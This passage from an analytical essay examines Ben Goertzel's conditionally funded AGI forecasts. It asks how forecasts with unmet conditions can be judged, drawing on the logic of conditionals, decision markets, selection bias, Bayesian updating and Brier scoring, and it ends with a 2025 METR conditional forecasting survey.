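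The AI field has its own evidence that the need for money distorts forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in 1982 that researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was scarce. Winston meant that exaggeration builds on itself because each applicant has to match the claims of the last one, which can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

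One could tell sincere optimism from salesmanship by comparing what a forecaster says to investors with what he tells colleagues in private, since a salesman would be bolder with the investors. It would also help to know whether he keeps to the forecast when he gains nothing from it, and whether he risks his own money or career on it. Offering to bet at the stated odds would be evidence of sincerity, as would agreeing to be paid in stages and to stop if an early stage failed. The most persuasive evidence is a forecast that goes against the speaker's interest, such as the scepticism about massive funding among researchers at AGI-09.

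Goertzel does quite well on these tests, which suggests that he believed what he said. He promised funders less in 2010 than he had forecast in an interview a year earlier, and he weakened his pitch by saying that AGI was very likely within thirty years even without new money. In 2024, when most of the money was going to his rivals, he was still forecasting AGI within a few years. He also spent decades on the work, some of it unpaid. But his sincerity doesn't make the dates any more accurate, just as it didn't for the students.

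### Goertzel's examination of his own wishful thinking

In his 2010 post on The Multiverse According to Ben, Goertzel wrote that he could be wrong or deluding himself, and that he had analysed himself a good deal to find out how far his hopes were shaping his views. He thought he was much more rational and self-aware at 43 than he had been. He admitted timing is hard to estimate for any software project, and harder for one that involves difficult research. He also allowed that the universe might be so different from what anyone understands that no design for a digital computer could work. He concluded that he was "not self-deluded in some shallow and obvious way".

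Few people asking for $25 million are as candid in public as Goertzel was. But introspection is a poor way to find the planning fallacy, because a biased estimate feels like any other to the person making it. Kahneman's team found the problem only when somebody asked about other teams. Goertzel checked whether the design made sense, whether he had read the relevant research and whether he had talked to enough experts, which are all questions about the plan itself. He mentioned the valuable lessons of Webmind in the same post, but did not mention that the company had expected to finish a human-level machine in 2002.

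Goertzel also had little to lose from a bad estimate as long as nobody funded the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has a 20% chance of success and its leader says it will probably succeed. An unconditional forecast has an 80% chance of being visibly wrong. If the forecast is conditional on funding that he has a 10% chance of getting, that chance falls to 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. A bolder claim may also make the funding more likely. Even an honest person therefore has little reason to be careful, though Goertzel did lose credibility with the mainstream researchers who laughed at him.

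A forecaster can take on more of the risk by saying in advance what would count as failure, as ERDA's planners did when they scheduled a date to reconsider the tokamak. Goertzel partly did this when he wrote that even if the toddler took seven or eight years, there would be "amazing, clearly observable dramatic progress" within three to five. But if the funders had seen nothing dramatic after five years, he could have answered, as he did about his existing software, that a partly built mind may do very little. To rule out that answer, they would have needed to agree with him beforehand on what the system should be able to do by then.

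## Can a forecast be tested if its condition was never met?

Nobody paid Goertzel $3 million a year, so the decade that he thought had an 80% chance of producing AGI never began. The year 2019 passed without AGI, but he had not predicted it by then without the money. Whether his forecast can still count as right or wrong depends partly on what "if" means, which philosophers have not settled.

### What an unmet "if" does

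In logic textbooks, "if A, then B" is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) traces it to the logic that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. It works well in mathematics, but it makes any forecast with an unmet condition true. On this reading, "If Goertzel gets $3 million a year, he will build AGI within ten years" is true because nobody gave him the money, and "If Goertzel gets $3 million a year, he will never build AGI" is true for the same reason.

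The definition still has supporters. *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026) attributes its odd results to misapplication and misreading, not to a flaw in its meaning. The philosopher Paul Grice had earlier defended it by arguing that a statement can be true and still mislead. David Lewis gave the example of someone who points at some wholesome mushrooms and says, "You won't eat those and live." The listener doesn't eat them, so the remark is true. Likewise, a researcher who was certain that nobody would fund him could promise any result in return for funding without saying anything false.

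However, the material conditional also has strange implications for what people believe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic sees a 10% chance that somebody will fund Goertzel and a 5% chance that he will succeed if funded. The material conditional is false only if he gets the money and fails, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. The sceptic would therefore have to be 90.5% confident in the forecast, which is more than Goertzel was.

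Frank Ramsey suggested a better account in 1929. People who argue about an "if" suppose that the condition is true, and then judge how likely the outcome is on that basis. Their confidence is a conditional probability:

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

For the sceptic this is 0.005 / 0.1, or 5%, as it should be. But Lewis proved in 1976 that no single statement has a probability that always equals the conditional probability. If Ramsey was right about "if", a conditional forecast doesn't predict any one fact, and it may be neither true nor false once its condition fails. We can still ask whether 80% was sensible given what Goertzel knew in 2009.

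After the deadline, people tend to restate the forecast as a counterfactual, saying that Goertzel would have built AGI by 2019 if somebody had paid him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, W. V. Quine pointed out in 1950 that every counterfactual would be trivially true if it were a material conditional. Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory avoids this problem. For example, somebody might be warned, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock," and then not touch it. Stalnaker asks us to consider a situation in which the person does touch the wire and everything else differs as little as possible from reality. The warning is true if the person gets a shock in that situation, which depends on whether the wire is live.

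Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) developed a similar theory but allowed for several situations that are equally close to the real one. That seems right for research funding. A billionaire might have funded Goertzel and left him alone, or a government might have funded him and demanded a useful application every year. If neither situation is closer to reality, "Goertzel would have built AGI" is true only if he succeeds in both, while "Goertzel might have built AGI" is true if he succeeds in at least one. The heading on Chace's website, "We could have had AGI by now if we had tried," is closer to the weaker claim, so it is much easier to defend.

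Read as a counterfactual, the 2009 forecast is a real claim about the design, the people and the difficulty of the problem. Evidence can still bear on that claim, even though nobody can observe the imagined decade. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, somebody says, "If you go in you will get hurt," and the listener stays outside. The roof then collapses, so the warning was clearly right even though its condition was never met.

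### Bets that get cancelled

People who bet on conditional forecasts have a simple rule for this situation, which is to give everyone their money back. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, describes how such a market works. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if the outcome happens, and the market cancels every trade if the condition fails. The price shows roughly how probable traders think the outcome is, given the condition. (Dynomight is a pseudonymous blogger, and "futarchy" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for governing by such markets.)

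A market on the 2009 forecast might have required somebody to commit the $3 million a year by the end of 2010. Anyone who agreed with Goertzel would have paid up to 80 cents for a contract. With the condition unmet, the market would have refunded both them and the sceptics who bet against them in January 2011. The last price would have recorded what people thought, but no result would have shown who was right.

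Traders who expect a refund also have little reason to think hard about the forecast or study a 900-page book on CogPrime. A sceptic who values the contract at 5 cents and sells it for 80 expects to make 75 cents if the team gets its money. If there is only a 10% chance of funding, the expected profit falls to 7.5 cents, and the sceptic would have to wait up to ten years to collect it.

*Replication Markets* (2020) describes the same difficulty with bets on whether published studies would hold up when other researchers repeated them. Most studies are never repeated, so most of the bets never pay out, and traders may concentrate on the few studies they expect someone to repeat. The paper proposes choosing at random which studies to repeat and raising the payoffs to match. If each study has a 5% chance of being chosen, the market multiplies the payoffs for a chosen study by 20. The average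 payoff is then the same as if every study were certain to be repeated, because 0.05 × 20 = 1.

A funder could have done this with AGI designs by listing twenty, picking one by lottery, giving its team $3 million a year for ten years, and multiplying the winning traders' payoffs by 20. Traders would have had a reason to study all twenty designs, even though the funder would have tested only one.

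The lottery is a simple case of a decision market. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) defines one as a set of conditional markets, one for each possible action, together with a rule for turning their forecasts into a decision. The obvious rule is to take the action with the best forecast. All the other markets then end in refunds, so traders whose bets wrongly kept a good project from being chosen never lose money for it. A rule that gives every action some chance of being chosen removes this problem, but it sometimes picks an action with a worse forecast.

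### Why funded projects may succeed more often

Even with careful traders, a market might not have shown an investor how much funding would help. Its price estimates how often funded projects succeed. Funders try to choose promising projects, so this rate can be high even when money adds little to a typical project's chances.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 AGI designs would work if funded. A funder's experts review them all and approve 90% of the good designs (45) and 20% of the bad ones (190). Of the 235 funded projects, 45 succeed, or about 19%. A design picked at random from the original list would have a 5% chance.

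Statisticians write the success rate among funded projects as P(success | funded), and the chance of success if someone intervenes to fund a project as P(success | do(funded)). Dynomight illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and healthier in other ways. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin reduces the risk only a little, if at all.

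By 2010, Goertzel thought he would probably need a spectacular demonstration to attract investors. If so, in the futures where he got the money, OpenCog had probably already done something astonishing, and a trader would rightly have given him better odds. An investor considering paying without seeing a demonstration needed a different and probably lower number. Goertzel presumably meant his 80% as advice about what the money would do, but "with proper funding" fits either meaning.

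The bias can also run the other way. If investors choose the most confident salesmen, and those people have the worst designs, funded projects will do worse than a random selection.

Dynomight argues that making the market itself choose the project doesn't remove the bias. In the example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders bid on both, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund. Coin A is the better choice based on what people know at the start. But if the truth about coin B may come out during the bidding, a contract on B is worth more. If B turns out to always land heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the holder wins, but if it turns out to always land tails, the holder gets a refund. An untested AGI design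 is a lot like coin B, because nobody knows at the start whether it will work.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson quotes Dynomight's report that Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who did bid the price of coin B far above coin A's before anyone revealed what coin B was. Hanson accepts the result but thinks organisers can avoid the problem. He thinks the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then comes out, and somebody decides after that. He would announce the time of the decision, use the prices from just before it, and also allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows.

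That could work for a decision such as whether to dismiss a chief executive next week, but it would be much harder for a ten-year research project. Investors study a design before they pay, and they usually pay in stages and drop projects that disappoint them. New information keeps arriving between the forecast and the later decisions, and Hanson warns against that order. Someone could run a separate market before each stage, as he suggests for decisions with no fixed date, but each market would cover only the next payment.

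In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests that an organisation should randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This costs less than randomly adopting bad proposals, and it shows what happens when good ones aren't adopted. For AGI funding, it would have meant approving Goertzel's plan but leaving a 5% chance that it would not be funded. Teams rejected at random would have been a fair comparison for those that got the money.

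A full lottery among similar teams is the cleanest method. As *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) proves, random assignment removes selection bias, so the average result in each group shows the average effect of being in it. Even a small lottery could be informative, as an example not taken from the textbook shows. A lottery might give ten AGI teams $3 million a year each for ten years, $300 million in total, and all ten might fail. If each team had an independent 80% chance of success, the probability of ten failures would be 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. Ten failures would therefore be very strong evidence against the optimistic forecast, but only weak evidence against the claim that such projects occasionally succeed.

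Still, this would be evidence about ten teams on average, and Goertzel could say that his was the exception. The funder would also have to keep paying all ten, because dropping the weak ones after three years would reintroduce selection bias.

### Unmet conditions and undefined ones

It is easy to check that Goertzel did not get $3 million a year for ten years, but much harder to say whether anybody has met Voss's condition of sufficient funding. If "sufficient" means whatever sum turns out to be enough, his forecast is true by definition, because any project that failed, whatever its budget, had too little money.

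One test of a condition is whether someone with the project's accounts and payroll records could tell if it was met without knowing how the project turned out. A budget of $3 million a year passes easily. "If we really tried" fails, and Goertzel's five-year forecast for Novamente does worst, because it assumed both enough funding and that everything went right, which nobody can judge until they know whether the project succeeded.

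Some conditions turn out to be ambiguous when someone nearly meets them. Goertzel's call for a concerted effort to fund AGI seemed definite until large companies spent heavily on approaches he considered dead ends. The condition would have had to name the approach beforehand to settle whether their spending counted.

### How much should a doubtful failure count?

Many real projects meet a condition only partly or arguably. Webmind's AI division probably had a larger annual budget than the smallest one Goertzel later proposed, but only for about three years. Bayes' rule can show how much the failure of such a project should change someone's mind. The numbers below are invented, except for the 80%.

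An advocate believes that a properly funded project has an 80% chance of success, and a sceptic believes that the chance is 5%. An onlooker thinks that they are equally likely to be right. If a project clearly has proper funding and fails, the advocate expected that 20% of the time and the sceptic 95% of the time:

odds for the advocate = 1 × 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

That is a probability of about 17%, down from 50%. One clear failure does a lot of damage to a confident forecast.

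Now suppose that there is only a 25% chance that the project met the condition, and that both sides expect underfunded projects to fail 95% of the time. The sceptic still expects failure with a probability of 0.95. For the advocate, it is

0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.7625

The odds become 0.7625 / 0.95, or about 0.80, and the onlooker's belief in the advocate falls only to about 45%. The table shows other cases.

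| Chance that the project met the condition | Belief in the advocate after a failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 75% | 29% |
| 100% | 17% |

If a project fails and it is unclear whether it was properly funded, its failure is weak evidence against the forecast. If each project has an independent 25% chance of having been properly funded, about seven failures in a row count as much against the forecast as one failure by a project that clearly was.

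The same calculation shows why the two sides may disagree about whether the project was properly funded, even if both reason correctly from their own assumptions. If the advocate is right, a properly funded project would probably have succeeded, so the failure suggests that this one was not properly funded. The advocate should therefore lower the probability that the project met the condition from 25% to 0.05 / 0.7625, or about 7%. The sceptic expected failure with or without proper funding, so the sceptic's estimate stays at 25%.

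An advocate would be mistaken to infer from a project's failure that it lacked proper funding, and then to dismiss the failure because an underfunded project is no evidence about properly funded ones. This reasoning keeps belief in the advocate's view at 50% through all seven failures, when it should have fallen to about 18%.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often defend a failed forecast by saying that its conditions were not met, and so keep their confidence in the theory behind it. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002) describes his research, in which he followed specialists in world politics as their conditional forecasts appeared to come true or fail. Another common defence was that the forecast was right but early. Experts in general were overconfident and reluctant to give up their beliefs, especially those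 who preferred simple theories and firm conclusions.

Voss's 2023 remark that focused AGI work had still not been well funded and Goertzel's complaint about dead ends both have the form that Tetlock describes. Either could still be right, because conditions do sometimes fail, and nobody ever paid for Goertzel's team of 33. But forecasters can make the same excuse when it is false. One check is to ask whether they would have applied the same standard to a success. If DeepMind had announced human-level AI in 2020, few people would have objected that it had never really been funded to work on AGI.

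### What would have changed Goertzel's mind?

Goertzel said in advance what would make him reconsider. In the 2008 comment where he estimated that testing his design would cost $10 million a year for a decade, he added that it would not trouble him if his time estimate was off by a factor of five. If it was off by a factor of ten, he would seriously consider working on brain scanning, quantum computing hardware or a completely different AGI design.

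| Error in the estimate | Time to human-level AGI | Dates if funding had begun in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 10 years | 2011 to 2018 |
| Factor of five | 15 to 50 years | 2023 to 2058 |
| Factor of ten | 30 to 100 years | 2038 to 2108 |

These figures are hard to reconcile. A decade of funding from 2008 would have ended in 2018, five years before the earliest date in the table's second row. If Goertzel had no AGI by 2018, the experiment was supposed to have refuted the design with reasonable certainty, yet he could still have believed that he was only slow by a factor of five. The two statements are consistent only if something other than a finished AGI would have shown by 2018 whether the design worked. He did not say what that would be, and he later argued that partly built systems show very little.

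He was also answering two different questions, whether the work is worth doing and whether the forecast was right. Someone who values AGI highly enough should carry on even if it takes fifty years, but the forecast's accuracy depends only on the date. An investor who had paid $10 million a year because of a ten-year estimate, and was still paying in year fifty, would have spent $500 million and would not have thought the estimate roughly correct.

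Adding a third possibility to the earlier example shows how a missed deadline would have affected his two beliefs. Suppose an onlooker gives equal chances to three views: the design works and has an 80% chance of success within ten years, the design works but takes at least fifteen, and the sceptic is right. After ten funded years without AGI, the probability of the first view falls from 33% to about 9%, while the second rises to 47% and the sceptic's to 44%. The onlooker's belief that the design works at all falls only from 67% to 56%.

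So a person could reasonably have kept believing in CogPrime after a failed decade, but not in the ten-year forecast. The planned $100 million experiment would have tested the date well but the design poorly, unless the team had agreed on some earlier signs of progress.

### Evidence that does not need the full budget

The roof's collapse proved the warning right because it showed the state of the building. Researchers can look for similar evidence about the 2009 forecast, but none of it is as decisive.

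Intermediate goals cost less than the final one. The AGI toddler was to take five years and $25 million, and a team could have set smaller goals for the first year or two. A goal is a better test the more the two sides disagree about whether the team will reach it. If the advocate gives it a 90% chance and the sceptic 10%, missing it multiplies the odds that the advocate is right by 0.1 / 0.9, or one-ninth, which is stronger evidence than the clear failure of the whole project in the earlier example. If both give it 90%, because the team could reach it with a few narrow tricks, an investor learns almost nothing from the result. Goals on which advocates and sceptics disagree are hard to find, and under Goertzel's theory they would come late.

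Researchers can also test the forecast's premises separately, without meeting its funding condition. One premise is that the computers of 2009 were fast enough. To test it, a laboratory could take the best methods known today, limit itself to the computing that $3 million a year would have bought in 2009, and see how capable a system it can train. Success would support the premise, but failure would be weaker evidence against it, because someone might still find a better method. The premise that a workable design already existed is harder to check, since the most direct test is to finish building it.

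Comparing projects by how much money they had is easy but runs into the selection problem. A project may have received a large budget because it was promising or its founder was persuasive, so any success may not be due to the money alone. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be about equally good. AGI research in the 2000s had too few grants for that. Comparing one project with itself over time may be more useful. If lack of money was the main obstacle, a team should have completed more of its design per year when its funding rose and less when it fell. This still requires a consistent way of measuring how much of the design is complete.

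### A testable version of the 2009 forecast

The 2009 claim already included a sum of money, a time limit and a probability. The table adds the missing terms as illustrations; Goertzel did not propose them and might have preferred others.

| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Money | At least $3 million a year in 2009 dollars, for ten years, committed by 31 December 2010 |
| Work | At least 20 full-time staff, all working on OpenCogPrime under Goertzel's direction, with no products to sell |
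| Start | The day of the first payment |
| Outcome | One system learns ten unfamiliar tasks at least as well as the median of 20 adults with the same instructions and practice time |
| Judges | Three people whom Goertzel and a sceptic choose together before the start; they pick the tasks in secret after the team submits its system |
| Probability with funding | 80% |
| Probability without it | A figure from Goertzel for the same ten years |
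| Early sign | After five years, the team's system passes a toddler-level test that both sides wrote at the start |
| Cancellation | The forecast lapses if the money doesn't arrive by the deadline, or if the funder stops paying before the end for any reason except a failed five-year test |
| Failure | If the system fails the five-year test and the funder stops, the forecast counts as wrong |

Choosing the tasks in secret prevents the team from writing a narrow program for each one. Requiring one system to learn all ten is a rough test of generality, and other judges might propose different tests. The exact choice of test matters less than having both sides accept it before they know the result.

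The last two rows keep the forecast from lapsing when a funder gives up on a hopeless project. Without them, the funder's withdrawal would mean that the condition had not been met, so the forecast could not be judged wrong. Goertzel might have refused the five-year test, since he thought that an unfinished mind could look feeble. He would then have had to accept that an investor who stopped early had learned nothing about whether the forecast was right, which would have made the money harder to raise.

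A single result cannot show that 80% was the right probability, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Forecasters deal with this by using scores such as the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If the project failed, Goertzel's 80% would score 0.64 and a sceptic's 5% would score 0.0025. If it succeeded, Goertzel would score 0.04 and the sceptic about 0.90. On average, a forecaster does best by stating the probability he believes. The scores become informative over many forecasts, so it would have helped if Arel, Voss and others had written theirs in the same form.

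### A conditional forecast from 2025

Some later forecasters have taken much more care with their conditions. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI progress would speed up at least threefold if AI systems became able to do AI research themselves. The participants were eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who had earned the title with accurate predictions on other subjects.

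The survey defined "threefold faster progress" using effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better methods. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing as an old one, and its methods need only half as much computing for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

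The experts and superforecasters gave that probability both with and without the conditions. The median without any condition was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. The medians were 20.5% and 18% on the condition that AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. Participants would have learned little from AI systems doing better than people on a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected that by 2027.

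A forecaster who gives both figures can be checked for consistency. Someone who answered 8% overall and 18% if the condition were met could consistently give the condition a probability of at most 8 / 18, or 44%, because a higher probability would push the overall figure above 8%. The survey's medians come from different people and needn't obey this rule. Goertzel gave an 80% chance with funding but no overall figure for the same ten years, so nobody could check him in the same way.

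The survey's condition also differed in kind from his. It was a possible observation about AI systems, and METR wanted to know how to interpret it if it occurred. An ordinary conditional probability is enough for that, whether good test results would *cause* faster progress or merely be a sign of it. But a funder reading a forecast about money needs to know what effect the money would have.

Even with careful definitions, METR saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI, while the superforecasters were split. The definition also relies on a theoretical panel of experts to judge when two models made with different methods perform equally well, so settling the forecast would require a real panel or a substitute. A condition such as "the fastest feasible progress" would be even harder to settle, because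 the judges would have to decide how fast AI could have advanced as well as how fast it did.
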